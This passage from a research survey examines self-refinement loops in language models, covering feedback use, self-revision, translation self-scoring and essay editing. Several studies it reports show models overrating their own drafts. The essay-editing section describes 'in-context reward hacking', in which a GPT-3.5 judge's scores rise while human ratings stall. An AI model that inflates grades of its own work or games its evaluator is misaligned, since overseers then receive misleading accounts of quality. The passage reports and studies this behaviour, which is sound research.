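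Another model, o4-mini, then sorted the problems that Claude had still not solved on four of the tests by cause. It attributed 0% to 31% of them to faulty feedback and 63% to 100% to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver did not incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

"Resistance" is a misleading name for some of these failures, because it also covers solvers that tried to follow the feedback but could not. On one task, which applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, no solver scored above 20%. The 100% figures are also based on few problems, since AIME has only 30. Even when the correct answer was known, poor feedback accounted for at least a quarter of the remaining failures on two general-knowledge tests, MMLU Pro and TriviaQA.

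Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested possible causes of this resistance to feedback and mostly ruled them out. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers were no more resistant, and neither the familiarity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps made a clear difference. Different models got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the level the solver would have reached by fully using the feedback.

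Lee and colleagues measured how much correct feedback helps a model revise its answers. In the guided version of their test, the model received the checklist items that its last answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 began with 18.7% of problems fully correct. After five turns, it reached 20.8% without feedback and 98.4% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3% and 94.7%. Llama 3.1 8B ended at 1.0% without feedback and only 30.1% with it.

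Much of this gain came from learning what the checklist required. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without marking the failed items, it reached 75.8%, closing well over half of the gap between its unaided and guided scores. Under the same conditions, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.6% to 48.2%, compared with 69.7% when it was told which items it had failed. When models received only half of the items, they fixed those and struggled with the rest. An error left out of the feedback therefore tends to survive into the final draft, even when the model follows all the feedback it receives.

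The guided scores may be too high for two reasons. Most checklist items came from reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the answer. GPT-4.1 also decided both which items had failed and whether the final answer passed, and its feedback counted as correct even when it was wrong.

### Feedback from users

People who use chatbots often point out mistakes in passing. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how useful these remarks are. They extracted 1,000 cases from real conversations and used a model to exclude complaints that reflected only one user's taste, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, and Qwen3-8B, a small one, then tried to improve each answer with and without the user's remark.

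Without correct feedback, the large reviser resolved 70% of the cases and the small one 26%. With it, they resolved 89% and 53%. The small reviser gained more percentage points, but it still failed on almost half of the cases when it was given correct feedback.

A judge decided whether each problem had been resolved, but on these natural cases it agreed poorly with a human annotator, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.81 on a second set of cases, in which the researchers had planted the errors. One planted error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so that the command deleted every user. On this second set, feedback raised the share of problems judged resolved from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large reviser and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one.

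Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the revisions made with and without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed a planted error, Gemini chose it 80.9% of the time for the small reviser but only 54.6% of the time for the large one. Using Gemini to decide which revisions to keep would therefore reject many good ones.

Gemini 3 Flash was worse at recognising corrections to errors on which it had needed feedback itself. When it judged the small reviser's work, it chose the corrected version in 72.2% of these cases, compared with 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help.

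### Revision without outside information

In many loops, the model reconsiders its own work without a checker, a known answer or a user to rely on. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known case against this. It found that without outside feedback, models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems and sometimes made them worse. The models tested are now old, and evidence from 2026 is mixed.

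In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and five language models to answer a question, then look at an earlier answer and either keep or change it. People improved on both tasks, which were answering multiple-choice mathematics questions and guessing the star ratings of film reviews. The models' accuracy on the mathematics questions changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. All five models became less accurate at guessing the ratings, with mean squared error rising by 5% to 29%.

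Some of the harm on film ratings came from the instructions, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. A neutral prompt, which asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, led to far fewer changes and a smaller loss.

Tao and colleagues also compared revising an answer with answering the question again from scratch. They conclude that revision was never significantly better, but their results contain an exception. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% after revising and 53.0% after starting again. In runs of up to five passes, nearly all of any gain came at the first revision. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points on the mathematics questions.

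The models could partly detect their mistakes in mathematics, since they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They were worse at finding the right answer. When Tao and colleagues identified the wrong answers for them, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its mistakes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, and Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large about 17% each. With four options, guessing among the three remaining answers would correct 33%.

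*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from self-revision. The model writes eight separate solutions to a mathematics problem and refines each one over four rounds. In each round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and then corrects it. The method then selects the most common of the eight final answers. On the 500 problems in MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions and 29.6% when a separate scoring model chose among them.

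The self-critique accounts for little of that gain. With rewriting, correction and voting but no critique, the method scored 55.6%, so the critique added 2.4 of the 28.4 points gained over the best alternative. For the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method scored 81.6%, the method without the critique 80.4% and the best alternative 81.0%.

Differences in set-up explain most of the apparent conflict. Tao and colleagues mainly measured single revised answers from large models. Bilal and colleagues used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which had more room to improve, and took a vote at the end. A vote can cancel out scattered mistakes made during revision, as long as the right answer remains the most common one. Tao and colleagues' data show some sign of this too. After revision, the accuracy of a vote across their five models rose from 85.1% to 88.9% on mathematics, though it fell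 on film ratings.

Bilal and colleagues' full method also uses more computation than the plain vote. It generates 13 pieces of text for each of the eight solutions, or 104 in all, while the plain vote uses eight. They acknowledge that they did not give the two methods equal computation, so their results do not show whether refinement beats sampling more answers. More refinement did not always help. With eight solutions on one competition test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.5% with four rounds and 27.5% with five.

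Tao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that revision should bring no gain, because a model that sees only its own earlier answer has no new information about the right one and so cannot reduce its uncertainty. This seems too strong for mathematics, where the problem statement already determines the answer. The model lacks a correct derivation, which more work can sometimes supply. The argument is more convincing for film ratings, because the review does not fully determine the score and further thought cannot recover the missing information.

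### What a second attempt is worth

A loop that retries until its output passes a check can improve even if its feedback is useless, because each retry is another chance to pass. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) provides a way to measure this effect. Its method, iFlip, makes small edits to a text until a classifier changes its label, for example from "positive review" to "negative review". Success is defined as a change in the classifier's label, so the check is exact regardless of the feedback.

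The table gives the success rates, in percent, of edits by OLMo2-7B. The sentence-pair task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and the model may edit either sentence. The top row gives results for a different method, which prompts the model once.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | First sentence | Second sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 40 |
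| Retries, no feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 | 75 |
| Retries, random words named as important | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 | 80 |
| Retries, written critique | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 | 78 |
| Retries, classifier's confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 | 81 |

Most of the improvement came from trying again and stopping at the first success. Random feedback did about as well as a written critique, perhaps because naming any words pushes the model towards a different edit. The content of the feedback still had some effect, as pointing to the words that mattered most to the classifier led to 11% less editing than pointing to those that mattered least. Wang and colleagues also found that success fell when the loop continued after a valid edit, because later rounds undid it.

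The exact-length experiment gave a different result because blind retries seldom succeed at that task. Many edits will turn a positive review negative, but few drafts contain exactly 237 words. Feedback helps most when success by chance is unlikely and the reviser can follow directions. To show that feedback helped, an experiment needs to compare revision with feedback to the same number of attempts with no feedback or random feedback. In translation, a second pass without feedback serves as this control.

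### How much failure is the evaluator's fault

One way to estimate the evaluator's share of the failures is to measure what fraction of the failures that occur without outside feedback disappear when the model gets correct feedback. The table gives this fraction for the final scores in Lee and colleagues' test and for the natural cases in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study.

| Reviser | Failures without feedback | Failures with correct feedback | Share of failures removed |
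|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79.2% | 1.6% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 5.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 21.0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.4% | 30.3% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0% | 69.9% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 99.8% | 77.3% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, user feedback | 30% | 11% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, user feedback | 74% | 47% | 36% |

The figures from Lee and colleagues are probably too high, since their feedback could reveal parts of the answer. They also measure the loss from having no outside feedback, and wrong feedback could cause a larger or smaller loss. Even so, the evaluator's share generally grows with the reviser's strength, from about a quarter for the smallest models to more than nine-tenths for some of the largest. GPT-5 is a clear exception. It had one of the highest scores without feedback but made less use of the feedback than weaker models.

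This also helps explain why Madaan and colleagues attributed nearly all of the failures they examined in Self-Refine to the feedback, while Jiang, Zhang and colleagues attributed less than a third to it in *Feedback Friction*. In Self-Refine, the model wrote its own feedback without knowing the answer, so it produced many bad critiques. In *Feedback Friction*, the evaluator knew the answer, and most of the remaining failures came from the solver.

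With exact feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.2% of cases and Qwen3 1.7B on 83%. A developer using the small model would gain more from a better reviser than from a better evaluator. On tasks this simple, almost any failure by the strongest models would have to come from errors in the feedback.

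## Translation: models that score their own drafts

When nobody can supply correct feedback, the model that wrote a draft often judges it too. Translation is a good task for studying this because professional graders already score translations error by error. Researchers can have a model grade its own translations on the same scale and compare its scores with theirs.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison over ten rounds of refinement. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini and three open models, all now several generations old. Each model translated 100 sentences into English from each of Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. The researchers avoided pairs such as Chinese and English because the best models already translated these almost as well as people, which left little to refine.

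### How the study measured self-bias

Each model marked its own draft using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that human graders use. It listed every error it found, with the location, type and severity. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, so scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. The list of errors also served as the feedback for the next draft. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. The same model therefore wrote the draft, the feedback and the revision, and decided which version to keep.

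Xu and colleagues averaged self-bias over all the drafts:

self-bias = average of (model's own score − trusted score)

If a model gives its draft −7 and a human grader gives it −15, the model has overrated the draft by 8 points. An average of zero can still hide lopsided errors, so Xu and colleagues added a second statistic, distance skewness:

distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

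Here each x is the amount by which the model overrated one draft, and the sums cover all pairs of drafts. The result is 0 if the errors are symmetric around 0, and 1 if the model misjudges every draft by the same amount in the same direction. For example, a hypothetical model that underrates two drafts by 1 point and overrates a third by 2 has a self-bias of 0 but a distance skewness of 0.25.

For most of the experiment, the trusted score came from BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The researchers converted BLEURT scores to the MQM scale. For Yoruba, a graduate student also graded 50 translations per model from before the first round and 50 from after the tenth.

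### Ten rounds of rising scores

The table gives the averages for Yoruba before refinement and after ten rounds.

| Model | Human score | Model's own score | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

By the tenth round, all three models rated their own translations as almost perfect, while the human scores had hardly moved. Distance skewness rose too, from 0.452 to 0.692 for GPT-4. Gemini's starting self-bias of 9.62 does not match its two average scores, which imply 8.38, so its self-bias may have grown slightly more than the table shows. GPT-3.5-Turbo's self-bias grew least, but only because the score it gave itself started near the maximum and had little room to rise.

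One of the Yoruba sentences is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which got the animal wrong, turned the animals' age into their number and reversed the medical result. GPT-4 and the human grader both scored it −11. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently", "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "added" to "elaborated", but left all three errors in place. The human grader again gave the translation −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

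Self-bias also grew on a task where the loop did improve the output. The models had to write a text using about 30 given words, and a program checked which words were present. GPT-3.5-Turbo included every word in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% by the fifth round. Its estimate of its own success rose much faster, and the real improvement then levelled off.

Only one person graded the translations for Xu and colleagues, 50 per condition, so the exact size of the self-bias is uncertain. But GPT-4's own score rose by 6.4 points while the human score fell by 0.1, a gap that ordinary disagreement between graders is unlikely to explain.

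### Favouritism or selection

Some of this growth could come from the winner's curse rather than favouritism. If all ten of GPT-4's revisions were exactly as good as its first draft and its scores varied randomly around their average, the gate would keep the highest of eleven scores. Random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, less than the penalty for one major error, would put that score about 6.4 points above the average, which is as much as GPT-4's own score rose. This calculation is rough because it ignores the ceiling at 0, but it shows that selection could account for much of the growth.

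The same problem affects another experiment in the study, in which three open models applied best-of-n selection to their own translations, as developers sometimes do to choose training data. LLaMA2-7B's self-bias was 8.75 with one translation, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. DeepSeekMoE's rose from 14.8 to 18.5 over the same range. Mixtral's fell from 12.4 to 10.1 with four translations, then rose to 18.5 with 32. Xu and colleagues concluded from these figures that the procedure amplifies self-bias. But with random errors of about 6 points, selection alone could account for LLaMA2-7B's entire increase.

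The models showed self-bias before the first round, when each had written only one draft, so selection cannot explain this initial bias. The models may have favoured their own translations, or they may have been lenient towards all translations. The definition of self-bias does not distinguish the two, because it compares a model's score with a human's rather than with the model's scores for other writers.

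An experiment with paraphrases comes closer to separating these explanations. Xu and colleagues took 100 translations from a separate system, Madlad400-10b, and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini to reword them in their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations relative to BLEURT, so they were not lenient with everything. Rewording raised self-bias in all three models. BLEURT scores fell, while the models mistook the rewording for an improvement.

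This experiment had no gate, so selection was not the cause. But rewording can also smooth over the awkward phrases that reveal a mistranslation, which would make errors harder for any judge to spot. Having GPT-4 and Gemini grade each other's paraphrases would have tested whether each model was misled by its own style in particular. A similar test of the loop itself would have a different model run the gate on the same drafts.

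### Self-bias in current models

Later studies measure favouritism more directly by having several judges assess the same text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Writing better answers does not raise a model's measured favouritism, and no loop or gate inflates it.

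On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 0.09 positions. The models therefore do not need to be told which answer is theirs, and may be responding to familiar wording or content. The effect was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Ansari and colleagues compared each judge with other models, not with doctors, so the study does not show which judge is right.

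*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, which has the same lead author as *Pride and Prejudice*, used a similar comparison for translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each ranked all three models' translations of human-written sentences. For translations into English from languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, Gemini and Claude ranked their own translations 0.30 positions higher than the other two judges did, and GPT-4.1 ranked its own 0.44 higher. For translations from English into such languages, the differences were no more than about 0.1 in either direction. Yoruba to English, the pair with human scores in *Pride and Prejudice*, is therefore in the group where self-bias appears strongest.

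For languages with plenty of training text, these three models gave nearly all translations top marks, which made self-bias hard to measure. However, *FiRE* (2026) found self-bias in translation from English and Russian into Chinese, where GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B favoured translations by earlier versions of themselves more than human annotators did.

Some judges do not favour their own outputs. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, but Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's judgments of software tool use with scores from a program. GPT-5.4 overrated its own outputs by 0.012 on average, within the range of −0.024 to +0.034 for four other models' outputs, although the test could not rule out a bias on one of its measures. Tool calls are easier to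 check against fixed rules than translations are, which may leave less room for a preference in style. To know a judge's self-bias, a developer has to measure it on the task in question.

### Smoother text with the same mistakes

The translations in Xu and colleagues' loops became easier to read, although the human scores did not improve. Over successive rounds, translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini scored higher for fluency and understandability on UniEval, a learned metric that scores each quality separately.

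In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in literary translation, using newer models and far more human grading. Professional translators assessed over a million words in seven language directions. In one condition, the model received a general instruction to improve its translation. In another, it listed the errors in its draft before revising. The table shows how human scores changed from the first draft. The first four columns of figures are for the general instruction.

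| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall, listing errors first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | +5.5 |

Refinement improved the translations overall, but accuracy fell slightly for the three models with the best first drafts. Asking models to list errors first never produced a larger overall gain than the general instruction, and for DeepSeek-V3 it removed most of the gain. The errors models found in their own drafts overlapped little with those a separate judge found.

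In a smaller comparison, translators chose between DeepSeek-V3's first and refined versions. Leaving out ties, they preferred the refined version's fluency 97.5% of the time and its accuracy 76.1% of the time. The accuracy result varied by language, with the refined version winning 37 of 40 comparisons in Spanish but only 14 of 27 in German.

Tan and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3's confidence in a word predicted no better than chance whether it would change that word. If its edits targeted errors, it might be expected to change the words it had been least confident in. When it refined its translations sentence by sentence, it assigned the new text a higher probability as text in the target language, but a lower probability as a translation of the original. These edits look more like a general rewrite in the model's own style than a search for errors.

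### Over-editing strong drafts

A model that revises a draft towards its own style can make the draft worse if it was better than what the model would have written. Tan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B revise translations by DeepSeek-V3, and a third model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the results out of 100. Qwen's own translations scored 64.8 and DeepSeek's scored 85.7, but one round of revision by Qwen lowered DeepSeek's score to 75.9. When DeepSeek revised Qwen's drafts instead, the score rose from 64.8 to 83.1.

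Liu and colleagues found over-editing even when each model revised its own translation. In the parliamentary experiment, seven open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters translated between English, German, Spanish and Chinese and evaluated one another's drafts. The table gives mean xCOMET scores out of 100 after one revision.

| Translator | First draft | With its own feedback | Average over all evaluators |
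|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79.26 | 75.16 | 78.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.66 | 81.89 | 82.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.56 | 80.70 | 81.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.76 | 82.49 | 83.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.84 | 82.72 | 82.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.55 | 83.39 | 82.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.60 | 83.47 | 83.41 |
| Mean | 83.46 | 81.40 | 82.13 |

Averaged over all evaluators, scores fell by 2.2 to 2.7 points for the three best translators and changed by between −1.7 and +0.9 for the other four, as the earlier critic model predicts. The pattern was similar across language directions. Feedback raised scores by 3.29 points from German to Chinese, where first drafts averaged 70.89, and lowered them by 5.01 from English to Spanish, where first drafts averaged 87.63.

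Self-feedback gave the lowest mean score, at 81.40, but the shortfall comes entirely from the four weaker translators. The two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with their own feedback than with the average evaluator's. The weaker translators may also have been weaker evaluators, whose feedback would have been poor for any model's drafts, so the low mean doesn't confirm that self-bias harms the loop.

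In the control condition, models made a second pass without feedback, and scores rose by 0.39 points on 2,700 examples (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.70). Revision alone therefore did not lower scores on average, but scores fell when the models also had an evaluator's comments. A second round of feedback lowered them further, from a mean of 81.95 to 78.79 on a subset with three of the translators and two language directions.

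### Short and long feedback

Liu and colleagues then tested whether it mattered how the feedback was presented. They had a separate model write a short and a long version of each of 29,400 comments, and told it to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The short version of the comment about heart disease identified the two inaccurate phrases and recommended revising them. The long version also explained what the translation got right, why each phrase was wrong and why 75 was a suitable score.

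After revision, translations scored 83.30 with short feedback and 80.67 with long feedback. Short feedback did better for every translator in every language direction. It also did better on a second learned metric, MetricX-24, by 0.54 points on a sample of 1,008. When evaluators wrote short or long feedback themselves, without the rewriting step, short feedback led by 1.15 points.

There is fairly good evidence that short feedback works better than long feedback, but the reason is uncertain. Rewriting the feedback did not always preserve its judgment, since only 70 of 84 sampled rewrites passed a strict check that their content matched the original. Within each group, short or long, length had almost no relation to quality. Extra detail may suggest more places to edit, or short feedback may resemble the instructions that models learned to follow in training.

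Short feedback still did not clearly improve on the first drafts. The drafts had a mean score of 83.46, but that mean covers the full set of translations, while the short-feedback score covers only a subset. The low score for long feedback probably came partly from rewriting the comments, not just from their length, because rewriting them while staying close to the original wording lowered the score by 1.87 points compared with the untouched comments.

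Two features of the experiment limit how far these results apply. The instructions asked evaluators only for a score, so the feedback was whatever explanation they added. Evaluators told to find and describe errors might have done better. Also, all the quality scores came from learned metrics that used the source text but no reference translation, and no person checked whether the revised translations were worse. Such metrics have biases, which become a more serious problem when developers grade translation systems with the same metric they optimise for.

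### When feedback on translations helps

Xu and colleagues made their loop work by replacing the model's own feedback with feedback from *INSTRUCTSCORE* (2023), a learned metric that compares a draft with a reference and reports the location, type and severity of each error. With this feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini improved steadily over five rounds, as measured by BLEURT. In the example about the mice, the human grader's score for GPT-4 rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions, and the final version gave the correct animals, age and medical history.

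The researchers describe this as external feedback, but the evaluator's access to a correct translation matters more than its being external. With that reference, it could recognise mistakes that a model with a poor grasp of Yoruba would miss, though it did not pass on the correct wording. The feedback and the BLEURT scores used to measure success both relied on the same reference. The experiment does not show that an external evaluator without a reference would have helped.

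Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on that point in *LLMRefine*. They used tens of thousands of translations that people had marked up to train a model to find errors in new drafts without a reference translation. The language model PaLM 2 then revised only the drafts that the error finder had flagged. For English to German, 465 of 2,037 drafts were flagged, and their MetricX score rose from 77.0 to 78.6 after revision. For Chinese to English, the score of the flagged drafts rose from 66.1 to 68.8.

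Leaving drafts with no reported errors alone mattered at least as much as the feedback. When PaLM 2 was given a general instruction to improve every English–German translation, the mean score over all 2,037 fell from 83.1 to 78.9. The mean for the 465 drafts with reported errors barely changed, at 77.1. These means imply that the other 1,572 drafts lost about 5.5 points on average. The same instruction did almost no harm to Chinese–English drafts with no reported errors, so over-editing depended on the language pair as well as the quality of the draft.

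For the flagged English–German drafts, professional translators preferred the *LLMRefine* version 38% of the time and the original 16% of the time, and were neutral about the rest. They also preferred it to versions revised using only a score as feedback, by 33% to 27%. For Chinese to English, telling the model where an error was improved the translations by 0.7 MetricX points over telling it only that the sentence contained one. Adding the error's type and severity brought further gains.

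In English–German translations, the error finder marked only 21% of the characters that people had marked as wrong, and only 28% of the characters it marked had also been marked by people. These strict measures may understate its usefulness, because a reviser can often repair a phrase without knowing exactly where the error begins and ends. Revisions based on human markings scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than revisions based on the error finder's.

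*LLMRefine* also tried a looser gate than the one in *Pride and Prejudice*. A better-scoring revision always passed, and a worse one passed with probability

e^((new score − old score) / (nT))

where n is a constant and T starts high and falls by 10% each round. The gate therefore accepted some apparent setbacks early on and became stricter later. After five rounds, translators preferred its results to those of the strict gate by 31% to 22%. Here the scores came from a model trained on human judgments and not from the translator itself, so a looser gate might not help a model that grades its own work.

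The results of *LLMRefine* and of Liu and colleagues are compatible. The helpful feedback in *LLMRefine* consisted only of a phrase, an error type and a severity. It came from an evaluator that had learned from human graders, and drafts that appeared sound were not revised. In Liu and colleagues' loop, general-purpose models commented on every draft, including many that needed little or no change.

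Locating errors precisely is not enough if the evaluator has no more information than the translator. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) started with product text that an older Claude model had translated from English into German. Claude Opus 4.5 marked the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired them. With a standard error-marking prompt, the COMET score rose from 86.39 to 86.47, and more detailed instructions brought it to 86.57. When the evaluator was also given similar passages from the company's approved translations, the score reached 89.93. Those passages probably supplied preferred terms and phrasing that neither model could have inferred without them. These results come from automatic metrics, but COMETKiwi, which uses no reference translation, also rose only when the approved passages were included.

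The findings on explanation are harder to reconcile. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied factual errors in summaries, using one model to detect faulty sentences, another to write feedback on them and a third to revise the summary. On one set of summaries, feedback that gave only the location of an error raised GPT-4's rating of factual accuracy by 0.19 on a five-point scale. Feedback that also explained the error and suggested a correction raised it by 0.39. The extra text gave the reviser a correction to use, whereas much of the long feedback in Liu and colleagues' example was praise, qualification and a defence of the score. Longer feedback is probably useful if it includes a correction.

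The separate detector was most useful with small critics. Without it, critics built on 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models reported no error in 99% of the sentences that people had marked as faulty. With it, they found the same error as the human annotators 58% of the time. GPT-4 did better without the detector. It matched the annotators on 76% of faulty sentences, but on only 61% when it saw just the sentences the detector had flagged. A detector can prevent needless edits to good text, but the critic never sees the errors that the detector misses.

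## Essay editing: a judge and a writer that share a model

Unlike a translation, which can be checked against its source, a personal essay has no correct version. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised college application essays over several rounds, and people graded every version. Both models are now several generations old, but the study's design separates a judge's general leniency from the effect of the conversation in which it judges, which the translation studies could not do.

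### Five rounds of editing

The researchers began with 23 essays that people had written before chatbots were common. One copy of the model acted as the judge and another as the writer. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. It also gave an overall score and wrote comments. The writer then revised the essay. The loop ran for five rounds without a gate.

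The writer and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds of their conversation, which gave four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, each model produced 92 sequences of six versions, counting the original.

The human raters used the same rubric. All were native English speakers who had studied or taught the humanities. Three raters scored each version, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence. An *offline judge*, the same model without the conversation, also scored each version, and its scores never reached the writer.

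With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores levelled off and fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for conventions. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Pan and colleagues call the in-loop judge's divergence from the human raters *in-context reward hacking*, meaning reward hacking that develops within a conversation without any change to the model's weights.

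GPT-4's judge was also too generous, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the two diverged less.

One of the published GPT-3.5 sequences shows how the scores could rise. In the original essay, a student arranges a practice for a choral speaking team, finds that hardly anyone has come, and learns to inspire people instead of forcing them. The table gives the judge's scores, including one for originality, a fifth criterion that is missing from the paper's description of the rubric.

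| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The judge had only praise for version 2, and the writer returned it unchanged as version 3. The judge then lowered the score for details from 9 to 7 and asked exactly how the student had built trust. The writer did not explain this in version 4. Instead, it cut the student's closing joke about reaching the top three and added general remarks about an "empathetic and inclusive approach". The judge raised the score for details to 8.

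### Why the judge's scores rose

Selection by a gate could have inflated the scores in the translation loop, but not here.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge had the same blind spots, so the writer made changes that the judge wrongly scored as improvements. But the offline judge used the same model and rubric, so if GPT-3.5 simply overrated a certain kind of bad essay, the offline judge should have overrated those essays too. Shared blind spots could still explain why the judge's advice stopped helping, because the offline comparison tested only its scores.

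The conversation is a better explanation for the inflated scores. It included the judge's earlier scores and advice, which may have led the judge to rate an essay higher just because it had been revised. In the choral speaking example, the judge repeated whole sentences of praise from one version to the next. The rubric may also have lost influence as the conversation grew and the instructions became a smaller part of the model's input.

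Anchoring on earlier scores and drift from the rubric would each explain why the gap between judge and human scores was wider when the writer and judge both saw three earlier rounds than when both saw one. Neither easily explains the results when the two saw different numbers of rounds. When the judge saw three rounds and the writer saw one, the judge had just as much history to influence it, but its scores did not differ significantly from the human ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the same history matters more than its length, but this is uncertain. A significant gap in one setting and a non-significant gap in another do not prove that the settings differ, especially with 23 essays in each.

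The design therefore gives good evidence that the conversation inflated GPT-3.5's scores, but it cannot separate anchoring from drift. Hiding the earlier scores while keeping the earlier essays visible would help distinguish them. The experiment also cannot show that sharing a model matters, because the writer and the judge were always the same model.

*MaRGen* (2025), a system that writes market research reports, raises the possibility that its reviewer scores later drafts higher because it expects them to be better. A model that compared two drafts without knowing their order still preferred the later one, so expectation was not the only cause. However, the model may have preferred the later drafts' style whether or not they were better.

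### Reviewing in a new conversation

If the conversation biases the judge, a simple remedy is to start a new one for each review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 code samples, documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Reviews in a new conversation had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original conversation. F1 combines the share of errors that a review finds with the share of its complaints that are right.

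A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the new conversation. Song had first reported that the new conversation was clearly better here too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. A new conversation may therefore help mainly with repeated reviews, which fits the essay experiment, where the gap opened over several rounds. Even in a new conversation, Claude found only 27% of the planted errors.

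### Costs that the score leaves out

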